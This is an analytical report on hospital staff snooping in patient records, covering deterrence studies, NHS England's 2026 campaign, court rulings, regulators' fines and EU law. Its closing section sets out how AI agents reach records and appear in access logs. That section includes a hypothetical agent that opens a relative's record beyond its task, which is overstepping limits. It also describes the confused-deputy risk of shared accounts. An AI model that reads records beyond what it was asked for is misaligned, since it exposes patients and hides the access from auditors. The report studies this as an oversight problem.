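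In their main results, Yan and colleagues set the harm of an abandoned proper request at 1 and the harm of a missed same-surname snoop at 400, so losing some proper requests to deter snoops looked worthwhile. Raising the harm of an abandoned request to 5 or 10 weakened the advantage. With 50 audits, it fell from 47% to 36% when that harm was set at 10. They prove that the best policy uses no warnings once the expected harm of scaring off proper users exceeds the loss from a missed snoop. For same-surname alerts at the start of the day, that happens when the harm of an abandoned request is set at about 11.

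A hospital would therefore need to know whether an abandoned request does more than one thirty-sixth as much harm as an act of snooping. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect measure exists. Some users who quit have opened the wrong patient's record or can get the answer from a colleague, so the harm is trivial. A few may have been snoopers, whom the warning was meant to deter. But if a nurse gives up on checking an allergy because sharing the patient's surname triggered a warning, the harm could be greater than that of an idle look at the record.

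A snooper could also exploit the game by quitting at each warning and trying again until none appears, since unwarned users usually face no audit under the best policy. Yan and colleagues reply that quitting reveals the snooper, and they reserve 1% or 5% of the audit budget for investigating people who return. With 50 audits a day, a 1% reserve is half an audit, so it would be used up if even one of the 24 proper users who turned back reopened the record later because she still needed it.

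A snooper could also wait until late in the evening, when past logs predict few further alerts and the system has used up its audit budget. The researchers counter this by no longer lowering the forecast once it drops below a set level, which leaves some audits for the night.

The assumption that employees act rationally is the hardest to defend. Yan and colleagues call it strong and say that wide deployment needs a more robust version. An employee who opens a famous patient's record on impulse probably hasn't compared a 2% risk with a 4.8% one. She also can't know the policy unless the hospital publishes it or she works it out from colleagues' experience. A hospital would be reluctant to announce that it doesn't audit anyone who sees no warning.

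### An email the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial of email warnings at a large American academic medical center. The trial followed 444 professional medical staff whom the hospital's monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018 for opening a record without being on the patient's care team.

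The hospital emailed 219 of the 444 employees on the night of the access. It told each of them that it had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, then applied its usual policy to all 444.

By the end of July, 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) had offended again, compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40%). Those 90 made 326 further improper accesses, more than a quarter of them within ten days of the first.

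Of the 326 repeat accesses, 313 involved the same patient as the first, as did all four in the warned group. Employees might return to a record this way to follow a relative's illness or a colleague's pregnancy, and the email evidently got them to stop. The trial provides much weaker evidence on whether a warning deters employees from snooping on a different patient, because only 13 accesses in the unwarned group were of this kind, and a handful of people could account for all of them.

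The result fits the deterrence calculation. An employee who has opened a record and heard nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody checks. An email a few hours later shows her that the hospital noticed, which raises her estimate of q for that patient from almost zero to almost one. But some employees may instead have learned from the email that the rule applied to a relative's record, or have felt ashamed. The trial can't separate these explanations. The difference matters to a hospital because, if the email worked by teaching the rule, good training could achieve the same result before the first offence.

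There are several reasons to treat the study with caution. Jiang and colleagues call it a nonrandomized controlled trial, but also say that the hospital chose at random which employees to warn. They do not compare the two groups by job, department or relationship to the patient. Culbertson, one of the three researchers, worked for the monitoring-software company Protenus. The methods section also contains a sentence about comparing hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which plainly belongs to another study. The error doesn't change the counts, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely.

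None of this is likely to explain the difference between 2% and 40%. A modest imbalance between the groups could shift the figures by a few percentage points. If unwarned employees heard about the emails from colleagues, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

For a hospital that wants to copy the trial, its treatment of false positives is a bigger problem. The emails went out on the night of the access, and Jiang and colleagues report that all the accesses were "later verified" as breaches. A monitoring system with no false alerts would be extraordinary, given how many alerts elsewhere turn out to be false. More likely, the 444 are the confirmed cases, and the trial did not count employees who were flagged but had a proper reason for the access. If those employees outnumber the snoopers, how they react to an accusing email matters a great deal.

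All 444 staff in the trial had already opened a record improperly, so it also did not measure first offences. A hospital could study them by introducing the emails in some departments before others and comparing how many staff in each department offend for the first time.

### Certainty and severity

The severity of punishment may matter less than the belief that somebody is watching, if a gentle email with no specific threat can stop most repeat offences. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019) reports a survey of staff at a Taiwanese medical center that covered both. In early 2015 the researchers distributed 350 questionnaires in departments willing to take part, and they analysed the 303 complete replies. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7 on how severe and certain punishment was, how closely the hospital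 monitored its computers, and whether they intended to follow the privacy policy.

All three beliefs were associated with a stronger intention to comply, with standardised coefficients of 0.16 for the severity of punishment, 0.36 for its certainty and 0.41 for monitoring. A coefficient of 0.36 means that if two employees differ by one standard deviation in how certain they think punishment is, but hold the other two beliefs equally strongly, their intentions differ on average by 0.36 of a standard deviation. The association with certainty was somewhat weaker among employees who believed that the hospital monitored them closely. Kuo and colleagues note that a meta-analysis of criminological studies also found certainty more important than severity, especially for white-collar offences.

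The survey is weak evidence for ranking severity against certainty. These were closely correlated, at 0.71, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. One of the two statements on severity was "My hospital disciplines employees who break EMR [electronic medical record] privacy rules", which is about whether punishment happens at all and so is closer to certainty.

The survey also asked only whether respondents intended to follow the policy, and didn't compare their answers with their later activity in the access log. Few people will tell their employer's coordinator that they don't intend to comply, even anonymously. An employee who sincerely intends to comply can still open an ex-husband's record when he is admitted.

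Sanctions may not be the main influence on honest staff. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 312 staff at what appears to be the same hospital, since the staff numbers match exactly. Habit predicted staff's intention to keep complying, and it was stronger in people who felt able to follow the policy, thought it useful, and had the resources to follow it. This survey has the same limits, but it suggests easier measures than punishment. For example, employees who can look up their own test results through a patient app have less reason to use the staff system.

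### NHS England's campaign

NHS England started a campaign emphasising punishment in July 2026, after the dismissals in Nottingham and several other cases had become public. Screensavers and posters told staff not to "let curiosity kill your career", and NHS England's chief executive, Sir Jim Mackey, warned that snoopers could face dismissal or prison, according to its *NHS warns 'snooping' staff face sack or prison for inappropriate access*. The campaign aims to reduce improper access by making staff understand the consequences and the risk to their careers, according to its resource page, NHS England's *Accessing Patient Data* (2026).

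In September Mackey wrote to every trust again. According to NHS England's *NHS staff suspected of snooping on patient records to be immediately suspended*, trusts should suspend suspects at once and cut off their access to NHS systems during the investigation. If a trust dismisses a doctor, nurse or other registered professional for snooping, it should refer them to their regulator, which can end their right to practise. A receptionist has no registration to lose, so L is now much larger for registered professionals than for other staff who use the same system.

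Suspension had been uncommon. Eastern Eye's *NHS makes a major change after staff were caught snooping* reports that suspects could previously stay in their jobs during investigations lasting days or weeks. The trusts in the Sky News and Health Service Journal survey counted only three suspensions in five years, although some may have left out suspensions that ended in dismissal.

Mackey also told staff that anyone who snoops "will be found out". That isn't true for most patients' records. If the chance that an audit catches someone looking at a neighbour's record is one in a thousand, the loss has to be 999 times the gain before snooping is no longer worth the risk. Losing a career might be that bad, but it would deter only someone who thinks about a one-in-a-thousand risk when deciding whether to look. Cyber security expert Saif Abed argued in Digital Health's *NHS staff to face sack or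 prison for unlawful patient data access* that the NHS needed stronger auditing and enforcement.

The September instructions made audits more likely for one group of patients. They require spot checks of who opened the records after any high-profile incident, according to NHS England's *NHS rolls out new staff training to crack down on snooping*, published in November. Staff who know about the checks have good reason to expect that the hospital will examine every access to a famous patient's record. When an audit is almost certain, even a written warning is enough to make looking not worth the risk. For these patients, the spot checks probably deter staff more than the threat of prison does.

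NHS England credits the new approach with helping to identify possible improper access by two staff at Yorkshire Ambulance Service, after a tiger killed a man at a wildlife park. The case shows that the checks can identify suspects. If the two did snoop, the campaign of posters, threats and press coverage, which had been running for four months at most, did not deter them. But one case cannot show how many others it deterred.

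In November, NHS England also added warnings about dismissal to its data security training, which about 150,000 staff use each month. All staff must complete that module or an equivalent every year. Unlike the American email trial, the training includes people who have never snooped, so its effect on first offences would be worth measuring.

### The July guidance and its revision

Staff must be able to tell proper access from improper access if a threat is to deter only the improper kind. The guidance NHS England issued with the July campaign made this difficult. According to *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records* (Viggers, 2026), it said that "personal or professional curiosity" was never a legitimate excuse, including for looking up past patients without a valid reason. It also told staff not to use their direct-care access to manage complaints or defend legal claims.

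Doctors objected that this could cover ordinary good practice. The British Medical Association asked for clarifications. The Association of Anaesthetists complained in *NHS England's updated guidance on accessing patient records* that the earlier version had appeared to rule out following up a patient's progress, checking quality, and planning for a later operation. An anaesthetist may read an old record before surgery to find out whether the patient's airway was difficult last time. If she hesitates because she isn't yet assigned to the operation, the patient is at greater risk.

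The July wording was also hard to reconcile with existing official advice. The National Data Guardian (2025), who advises the English health service on patient confidentiality, had said that reflective practice, in which professionals review their own work, is integral to safe direct care. The Guardian added in the same paper that professionals could usually do this without confidential information.

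NHS England had revised the guidance by 19 August, when Pye reported that it now described access for "legitimate and appropriate work purposes" as not unlawful. The 18 September version, *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals*, condemns "personal curiosity" and no longer mentions professional curiosity. It lists reflective practice, reviews of deaths and complications, local clinical audit, and supervised teaching among the lawful purposes. Staff may also open records to help answer a complaint or legal claim, even if they were not involved in the care, provided they follow their organisation's procedures.

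The treatment of mistakes also became milder. In July, staff had to report an accidental access as soon as possible. Under the September text, someone who opens the wrong John Smith's record should stop reading once they notice, and report the mistake if the system keeps causing it. The guidance twice tells staff with a proper reason to open a record to "feel confident" about doing so, which suggests that some had lost confidence.

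The revised guidance settles some of the cases that caused difficulty in Nottingham. A nurse who helped resuscitate a man may look up what happened to him afterwards, if this is necessary for good care and follows local arrangements. But looking up a friend's blood tests out of worry is not allowed, and the guidance gives a nearly identical case as an example of unlawful access. The two cases differ in whether the nurse or the nurse's team took part in the patient's care.

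Privacy campaigners disliked the revision for the opposite reason. medConfidential's *NHS England makes another privacy mess (and will hide abuses from patients)* argues that the wider list gives more excuses to snoopers, and that NHS England cannot tell them from honest staff. The group would rather let patients see who opened their records.

medConfidential has a point about excuses. A snooper from the emergency department can now claim that she was reflecting on a case her team had treated, and an auditor will often be unable to disprove it. If the share of improper accesses that auditors recognise falls from 80% to 40%, the hospital has to audit twice as many to keep the same deterrent. But the July wording dealt with this by forbidding useful work along with the snooping. A hospital could instead ask staff to record the purpose when they open a former patient's record for reflection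 or audit. A note written at the time is harder to invent than an explanation given a year later, and the hospital can compare it with the professional's portfolio or the list of approved audits.

### How harsher punishment affects proper access

Even with clear guidance, a doctor who looks up what happened to a former patient could be wrongly accused of snooping. She will leave the record closed if what she would lose by being suspected, multiplied by how likely she thinks suspicion is, exceeds the value she places on finding out. If she would be suspended, and that loss is 2,000 times the value of the follow-up to her, any chance of suspicion above one in 2,000 is enough to stop her.

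Direct care is fairly safe from this effect, because a doctor treating a sick patient has a strong reason to open the record and a good defence if anyone asks. Opening records for follow-up and learning is more vulnerable. It brings the doctor little immediate benefit, it looks like curiosity in the log, and nobody complains if she doesn't do it. Much of the benefit goes to later patients, whom she will treat better if she learns that an earlier diagnosis was wrong. Because she bears all the risk of suspicion but receives only part of the benefit, she is likely to do too little follow-up even when the rules allow it.

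Immediate suspension increases S for everyone who comes under suspicion, including the innocent. The September announcement does not specify how strong the suspicion must be. If the Nottingham trust had suspended all 98 people its first audits identified, it would have suspended 59 whom it later cleared before any hearing. If it had suspended only the 48 it referred for formal investigation after interviewing staff, it would still have suspended nine people who had no case to answer.

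Those nine might have waited a long time. Mackey described investigations as taking days or weeks, but Nottingham announced its first outcomes fifteen months after it realised staff had been snooping. Even a doctor who is suspended and then fully cleared can go months without practising, and colleagues have to cover the shifts.

Suspension is meant to stop a suspect from using a working login to do more harm. That is a convincing reason to suspend an employee who is stalking a former partner or selling records, and cutting off access quickly may protect the patient from violence. For the more typical offender, the email trial suggests that suspension adds little protection. Only 4 of 219 employees looked again after a warning, so suspending all 219 would have prevented four repeat accesses. The trust could instead remove the employee's access to records and find them other work, which would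 protect patients and do less harm to someone who may be innocent.

Harsher penalties can also make it less certain that improper access has any consequences. A hospital can email an employee after a single alert, because a mistaken email causes only some annoyance and a short reply. If it suspended someone after every alert, a hospital with Vanderbilt's 461 alerts a day would soon be short of staff, so it has to investigate first and will get through far fewer cases. A ward manager may also decide not to ask the privacy office about a colleague if the question could lead to an immediate suspension. NHS England's November training covers how to report colleagues, but people will want to be surer before they report someone if the consequences are harsher.

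English hospitals already have the data to check whether the campaign has affected proper access. They could compare how often clinicians reopened the records of patients they had recently treated before the July guidance, between the guidance and its August revision, and after the revision. A dip in the middle period would suggest that the July wording frightened honest staff. Hospitals could also count how often employees with no evident link to a patient opened that patient's record for the first time. If the threats deterred snoopers, that number should have fallen and stayed down.

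## Patients, regulators and courts as checks on the hospital

A hospital that ran those comparisons would be checking itself, at its own expense, and could keep the results private. Suppose it hires a reviewer who finds ten cases of snooping in a year. The hospital pays the salary, investigates ten employees, tells ten patients, and may have to answer questions from a regulator and a newspaper. If it doesn't hire the reviewer, it avoids all this, and the ten patients lose their privacy without knowing it. A conscientious manager may hire the reviewer anyway, but has little financial reason to. Patients, regulators and courts can change that if they can find out what the hospital missed or make it expensive not to look.

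### A patient who recognised a name

In May 2018 a Dutch man published a pseudonymous book about his divorce. It included medical details about his former wife. The publisher was his new partner, who worked at the Bravis hospital. The former wife had been a patient there, and she asked to see the access log for her record. She read it with the hospital's data protection officer on 11 July.

*Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) comments on the court case that followed. The log showed that the employee had opened the record 79 times in four years, six of them with the emergency override. She had also opened the records of the patient's mother and daughter.

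During those years, the hospital's data protection officer checked the logs each month by picking a random day, scanning the entries for employees and patients with the same name and for other suspicious situations, and then checking two records from that day. A random day each month should have fallen on two or three of the 79 occasions. But for most of the period the employee was a secretary in the emergency department with unlimited access, and the hospital did not check accesses by such users. Even if it had, it would have found nothing in the log connecting her with the patient's former husband, but the patient could recognize the connection from the employee's name.

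### National logs that citizens can read

Some countries let every citizen make this check online. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) compared the national health portals of Denmark, Estonia and Australia. All three logged every access and showed the log to the patient, who could report anything odd.

Denmark sent patients a letter if a GP or specialist without a treatment relationship opened their data, rather than relying on patients to check the access log. The system inferred the relationship from hospital admissions, GPs' reimbursement claims and the national database of referrals. Leuven's system made a similar inference before opening a record. Denmark also audited a random sample of log files "bi-annually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. The checks found a small number of abuses each year, and a few of those ended in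 a criminal sentence.

The letter reaches patients who would never think to read a log, and they are the people most likely to know whether the access was proper. Like other checks based on treatment data, it could wrongly flag proper access. It also applied only to GPs and specialists, so a hospital clerk's access would have to be found by the audit or noticed by the patient.

In Estonia and Australia, the patient had to notice the problem and report it. Australians could ask for a text message or email when certain things happened in their record, but the log showed only which organisation had opened the record, not which clinician. At Bravis, a log like that would have shown the patient only that the hospital treating her had opened her record, which she would have expected.

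The Australian log had a second gap. The national record held summaries sent in by hospitals and GPs, and nobody could use it to search a hospital's own system, so a nurse who read the full notes there would not appear in the national log. Australia later moved from opt-in to opt-out registration, in 2019, so most residents now have a national record.

Nøhr and colleagues had figures on how many citizens logged in, but none on what they looked up, so it is unclear how many people read their logs. Many names in a log are also unfamiliar to the patient. The woman in section one would probably not have recognised the radiologist in another building. A hospital could reduce needless complaints by adding to each log entry an automatic explanation of the kind tested at Michigan.

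### One in ten patients

In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues (2024) analysed survey answers from 6,157 people in four countries with patient portals (Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden). All had received mental health care in the previous two years. About 11% said that their records had been seen by someone they did not want to share them with, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 16% in Finland. These are patients' own reports, so they may not show how common snooping is.

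The question covered much more than snooping. Patients could answer "yes" because a relative had demanded to see the record, because they didn't recognize a name in the log, or because a nurse they would rather have kept out had opened the record for a proper reason. Fagerlund and colleagues did not ask what had happened, but they suggest that a hacking incident may have raised the Finnish figure.

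The respondents were also an unusual group. They had followed a link on a national portal in early 2022, most of them used the portal often, and 77% were women. Nobody knows how well they represent psychiatric patients, or patients in general. Another 24% said they did not know whether anyone had seen their record against their wishes, and some of those who answered "no" must have been wrong, because patients can't easily detect a careful snooper.

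Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure the share of patients affected, whereas a hospital's audit measures the share of accesses that were improper. If staff had opened each respondent's record 500 times over the years, and the 11% had each had one improper access, about one access in 4,500 would have been improper. The survey is therefore compatible with improper access being rare in the log but still affecting many patients.

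### The American access report

American patients nearly gained the right to see the access log. The HITECH Act of 2009 required HHS to widen the list of disclosures that a patient can request. The existing list left out disclosures for treatment, payment and the hospital's operations, which make up most disclosures, and did not cover use by the hospital's own staff. In May 2011 HHS proposed going further than the law required by letting patients request an "access report" naming everyone, including employees, who had opened their electronic information in the previous three years.

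HHS expected the burden to be modest, because the Security Rule already required hospitals to record activity in their systems. Hospitals replied that the records were spread over many separate systems, in formats only a technician could read, and that merging them for one patient would take a lot of manual work. They added that patients rarely asked for the existing list, and that naming employees could expose them to harassment. In December 2018 HHS announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

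The objection about separate systems was sound, and Nottingham's first audits missed people for this reason. But a hospital that can't assemble the log for a patient can't assemble it for its own auditors either, so internal review was weaker than it appeared. Few people request the reports, so providing them costs little, which weakens the hospitals' argument about cost. Harassment is a serious risk, particularly for staff in psychiatric and emergency care. A hospital could withhold a name when it has evidence of danger, which would affect far fewer patients than withholding all names.

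### *I v. Finland*

A patient can also lose a court case because a log is missing. The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights' *I v. Finland* (2008) was a nurse with HIV. She worked in a public hospital's eye clinic from 1989 to 1994 and was a patient in the same hospital's infectious disease clinic. Early in 1992, colleagues' hints and remarks led her to suspect that they knew her diagnosis. At the time, hospital staff could freely open the patient register, which included diagnoses.

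That summer the hospital registered her under a false name and limited access to each patient's records to the clinic treating that patient. In 1996 she asked the regional authority to find out who had opened her record. The hospital could not tell, because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed them by working unit instead of by person, and deleted them when the file went back to the archive. The hospital started to log each user in March 1998, after the authority told it that the system should record every consultation.

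She sued for damages and lost. The Finnish appeal court found her account credible but saw no firm evidence that anyone had opened her record unlawfully. Only a log could have proved her claim, and the hospital had failed to keep it. The court also ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs.

In July 2008, sixteen years after the patient's colleagues first made remarks, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that the Finnish courts had overlooked the hospital's poor record keeping when they required her to prove that lax security had led to the spread of the news. It awarded her €8,000 for distress, the costs she had been ordered to pay, and a contribution to her own costs.

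Finland argued that its law already protected the nurse because she could claim compensation. The court answered that this was not enough, and that she was entitled to "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access". This is the strongest legal argument against relying on audit alone, since compensation cannot undo the disclosure of her diagnosis to colleagues.

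The ruling's reach is less certain. No hospital could literally "exclude any possibility" of improper access, since even the doctor treating a patient can read more than she needs. Finland had also argued that a hospital can't verify each request in advance when staff need records urgently, and the court did not reject that directly. It said that either restricting access to those treating the nurse or keeping a full log would have put her in a better position before the Finnish courts. It called the hospital's breach of Finnish data protection law decisive. It did not have to decide whether wide access with a complete log and serious review would be lawful, because this hospital had no proper log to review.

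### Bravis in court

A Dutch district court faced that question in September 2022, in the Bravis patient's claim against the hospital. It found nothing unlawful in the employee's permissions. The court considered her unlimited access as an emergency department secretary justified and proportionate, because a secretary there may need any patient's record immediately. When she later worked as a planner in intensive care, she could open this patient's record only by using the override, and the court accepted that arrangement too.

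The Bravis hospital lost on its review of the log. Management had set no policy, and the data protection officer had devised the monthly check on his own. The court held that the check was neither systematic nor aimed at risk, and was far too small for the hospital. Bravis argued that intelligent software for the task did not exist at the time. The court pointed to a 2013 report in which the Dutch regulator said that a hospital without such software should use enough people instead.

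The court also treated missing evidence very differently from the Finnish courts. Bravis argued that its employee could not have been the source for the book, because the relevant documents were under a tab that, according to the log, she had never opened. The court said that the hospital held the data and had not backed up this claim, and it accepted that she had passed the information on. Bravis was therefore liable on two grounds, as her employer and for its own inadequate review. If other courts follow this approach, hospitals with poor logs will find it harder to defend themselves, so they will have a financial reason to keep good logs.

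The judgment is less strict about wide access than the language of *I v. Finland*. The court did not consider whether the emergency department could have worked with narrower access, for example by limiting secretaries to patients who had arrived that day. The case also shows the limits of the override as a barrier, since the employee saw a warning that she lacked authorisation and continued six times.

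The patient needed the log for a hearing on 12 July, where she was trying to stop the book, but the hospital gave her a copy six days after it. She lost at first, and an appeal court did not ban further distribution until February 2019. The district court found the hospital's delay lawful because data protection law generally allows a month. It also noted that she had not told the judge about the log or asked for a postponement.

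### What regulators have punished

Regulators can act even if no patient sues. In some decisions they punish a hospital for granting too much access, and in others for failing to check how staff used it.

| Decision | Excess permission | Missing review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haga Hospital, Netherlands, 2019 | No | Yes, along with weak login | €460,000, later €350,000 |
| OLVG, Netherlands, 2021 | Not the stated ground | Yes, along with weak system security | €440,000 |
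| Seven care providers, Sweden, 2020 | Yes | No | 2.5 to 30 million kronor each |
| Yakima Valley Memorial, US, 2023 | Suggested by the facts | Not singled out | $240,000 settlement |

In the Haga case, the hospital found that 197 employees had opened a well-known Dutch patient's record, 85 of them improperly (its first count was 100). The Dutch data protection regulator fined the hospital and explained why in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2019). Staff could log in with only a username and password, although the Dutch standard for health care required a second factor, such as a staff card. The hospital also reviewed too little of its log. In 2018 it made six checks at the request of patients or staff and one on its own initiative, of the well-known patient's record.

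Haga planned to check six randomly chosen records a year, starting in 2019. It said the first three steps of a check took about eight hours, a third to a half of the work, so a full check took 16 to 24 hours. The regulator compared the six records with the hospital's 158,000 first outpatient visits and 28,500 admissions in 2017, and found the plan plainly insufficient. It approved of Haga's plan to review all overrides weekly, but said the hospital also had to control misuse by staff with ordinary permission.

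Haga estimated that checking even 1,580 records a year, or one for every hundred first outpatient visits, would take 25,000 to 38,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 14 to 21 people. More checking by hand would therefore not have solved the problem. In practice, the systematic review that the regulator demands requires software, despite its false positives.

A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to the Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines. The original decision also required Haga to pay €100,000 every two weeks, up to €300,000, if it had not improved by 2 October 2019. This threat was probably a better incentive than the fine. Suppose adequate review costs a hospital €180,000 a year, and a hospital that neglects it can expect a €350,000 fine once in twenty years. Neglect then costs €17,500 a year on average, far less than review. But once the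 regulator has set a deadline, the hospital would owe the full €300,000 within six weeks of missing it.

Between 2018 and 2020, a second Dutch hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, did not properly check who opened which records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reports in *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021) that OLVG made the required improvements in response to the Dutch regulator's investigation.

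Swedish rules require a care provider to analyse which staff need which data, and what the risks are, before it grants access. In December 2020 Sweden's data protection regulator announced the results of audits at eight providers. Seven had not done this analysis properly and had given staff wider access than they could justify, and the regulator fined all seven. The fines were for how the providers had granted access, so the regulator did not need to show that anyone had snooped.

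The Swedish regulator, now called IMY, also expects systematic review of the logs. In its checklist, *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, it asks providers to write down how they select entries, how many they check and how often, and to document each review. It suggests combining targeted and random selection, and lists accesses worth checking, such as those to children's data, those at unusual hours, and those where someone has overridden a block. IMY therefore accepts random sampling as part of a plan, though the Dutch regulator had rejected it as a plan in itself.

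IMY doesn't say how many entries a provider must review, since that depends on the provider's size and how well it selects the entries. The Dutch decisions establish that six records a year is too few, but a hospital that reviews six hundred still can't be sure it complies. A regulator could resolve this uncertainty by asking a few employees to make improper accesses under supervision and seeing how many the hospital finds.

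In the American case, 23 security guards in the emergency department at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital used their own logins to open 419 patients' records without a work reason. The hospital reported the breach, and HHS announced a settlement in June 2023. Like UCLA's 2011 settlement, it included outside monitoring, this time for two years. The guards could see treatment notes, which few guards could ever need, so narrower permissions would have prevented much of the harm. But the settlement addressed the hospital's security policies and procedures, and required a risk analysis, new policies and training, so it does not establish that the guards' access was unlawful in itself.

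Except for Sweden's, all these cases began, or may have begun, after snooping or another security failure became known. Only the Swedish method can reach a hospital where nobody has noticed a problem.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force on 26 March 2025, will give patients in the European Union a legal right to see who has opened their electronic health data, when, and which data they opened. This information will be free and available for at least three years after each access. Member states may limit the right in exceptional cases, for example when the information would endanger a health professional.

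The right may not always give patients the name of the person who opened their data. The regulation refers to the "healthcare provider or other individuals" who did so, and EU law counts a hospital as a healthcare provider. A country could argue that naming the hospital is enough, which would repeat the weakness of the Australian log. General data protection law offers limited help. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people may learn when and why someone consulted their data, but may learn the employee's identity only if they need it to exercise their rights and the employee's own rights are taken into account. The new right covers access through the national service for health professionals, so patients may not see access by a nurse who uses only her own hospital's system.

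Patients will also be able to restrict access to all or part of their data. A health professional can override a restriction when they need the data to protect someone's vital interests, and the patient can see afterwards that this happened. In effect, the regulation adds a break-the-glass override to European law. Countries previously handled this conflict in different ways. In 2017, documents that Australian patients had hidden stayed hidden even in an emergency, while Estonians could close their whole record except for time-critical data such as allergies.

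Most of the regulation applies from March 2027, but the patients' rights cover patient summaries and prescriptions only from March 2029, and test results, medical images and discharge reports only from March 2031. Until then, a patient who suspects that a neighbour has read her discharge report depends on her own country's law and on the hospital's willingness to show her the log.

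## How AI agents get access to records and appear in the logs

The Bravis patient discovered who had opened her record because the access log listed an employee she could connect with her former husband. If an AI agent had opened it, the log might have listed the clinician who gave the agent its task, an account that many clinicians share, or the agent itself, depending on how the hospital had connected the agent to its record system.

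### Systems already in use

Stanford's hospitals built ChatEHR, which loads a patient's record into a language model so that staff can ask questions about it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians gained access in September 2025. A clinician opens the chat window from inside a patient's chart and chooses which data to load. The window inherits the clinician's credentials and is already set to that patient, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025).

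ChatEHR also runs seven automations that read records without anyone opening a chart. Each applies fixed instructions to a defined group of patients, either on a schedule or when an event triggers it. One screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for hospice care, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Staff decide what to do about those patients, but no clinician needs to look at the other 560 or more records the software has read. The chat window accounts for 40% of ChatEHR's use, and direct connections from other software, including the automations, account for the other 60%.

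Duke University's hospitals use a system called Scout, which searches in several steps through notes, laboratory results, medicines, and pathology and imaging reports. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, count 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users in eleven months, covering 37,002 patients' records. Each task concerns one patient, and Scout keeps no memory of it. During a security review, testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. Duke has replaced the option to search a patient's entire history, which was expensive, with a two-year limit. The limit also reduces how much of the record a task can expose.

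OpenAI's connection to Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, is less restrictive. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account and can ask ChatGPT about any patient whose record that account can open. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that the connection is read-only and cannot override restrictions on a chart. In a hospital with broad role-based access, clinicians may still be able to ask about most patients.

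Epic's own tools come closer to writing in the record. According to Epic, AI Charting listens to a visit, drafts the note and queues orders, and the clinician then reviews the draft. Penny automates billing codes for clinicians' services at more than 200 organisations. TechTarget reports that future versions are meant to complete coding sessions and insurance appeals independently.

Epic also has a platform called Agent Factory, which hospitals can use to build agents that act across several workflows. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that early adopters were using it in August and that Epic plans a wide release in 2027. An Epic representative told MedCity News (2026) that hospitals would deploy these agents with "the existing guardrails and controls". It is unclear from that statement which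 account an agent uses when it opens a record.

### One request and three possible logs

Suppose the resident caring for the confused woman in section one asks an agent for help, and the agent can open any record the resident can. Scout's design would not allow this access.

1. The resident asks the agent to summarise the patient's history and draft an admission note.
2. The agent searches the patient's record and reads her recent notes, test results and medicines.
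3. It finds an old cardiology letter, which mentions that the hospital also treated the patient's sister for an inherited heart condition.
4. It searches for the sister and opens her record.
5. It drafts a note that includes the sister's diagnosis, and files it in the patient's record for the resident to sign.

A month later, the sister asks who has opened her record. The entry for step 4 could take three forms:

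| How the agent connects | User | On behalf of | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the resident's account | LEEANNA | | View cardiology note |
| Through a shared service account | AISERVICE | | View cardiology note |
| With its own identity and delegated authority | AGENT07 | LEEANNA | View cardiology note |

The first entry makes it look as though Dr Lee opened the record of a woman she has never treated. She may not know that the agent opened it. Hospitals have the same problem when someone uses a ward computer on which a colleague is still logged in. Scout usually answers within 40 seconds, so an auditor might guess from the speed of the entries that software was involved, but a guess is a poor basis for clearing or disciplining a doctor. The record system could add the name of the connecting software to each entry. OpenAI's Epic connection, for example, has a client ID that identifies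 the app separately from the clinician.

When an agent uses a shared account, the access log shows that software opened the record, but not for whom. A nurse who wants to read her neighbour's notes could ask the agent for a summary, and her name would not appear in the log. Flags based on volume would be of little use, because such an account normally opens thousands of records. The hospital would need a second log, kept by the agent's software, to match each access with the person who asked for it.

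A shared account also creates a risk of unauthorized access. The account can open every record, so the agent's software has to check whether the person asking may see the one requested. If it doesn't, the agent will fetch records that the person could not open alone, which computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. Duke's security review found that an early version of Scout relied on the Epic system to decide who could see which patient's records and did not enforce those limits independently. Duke resolved the finding before the wide release.

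In the third arrangement, delegated authority, the agent acts with permission from a named person, and the log names both. The business software company Workday already does this outside health care. According to Workday's *Agent Security*, its audit log lists the agent as "By User" and the person as "On Behalf Of User". Workday (2026) also distinguishes delegate mode, in which the system checks the person's permissions, from ambient mode, in which the agent acts as itself with its own permissions. Stanford's hospice screening resembles ambient mode because no clinician asks about each patient. A hospital could still put a name beside those accesses, such as the manager who approved the automation.

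| Question a month later | Resident's account | Shared account | Agent's identity with the resident named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose request led to this access? | Yes | No | Yes |
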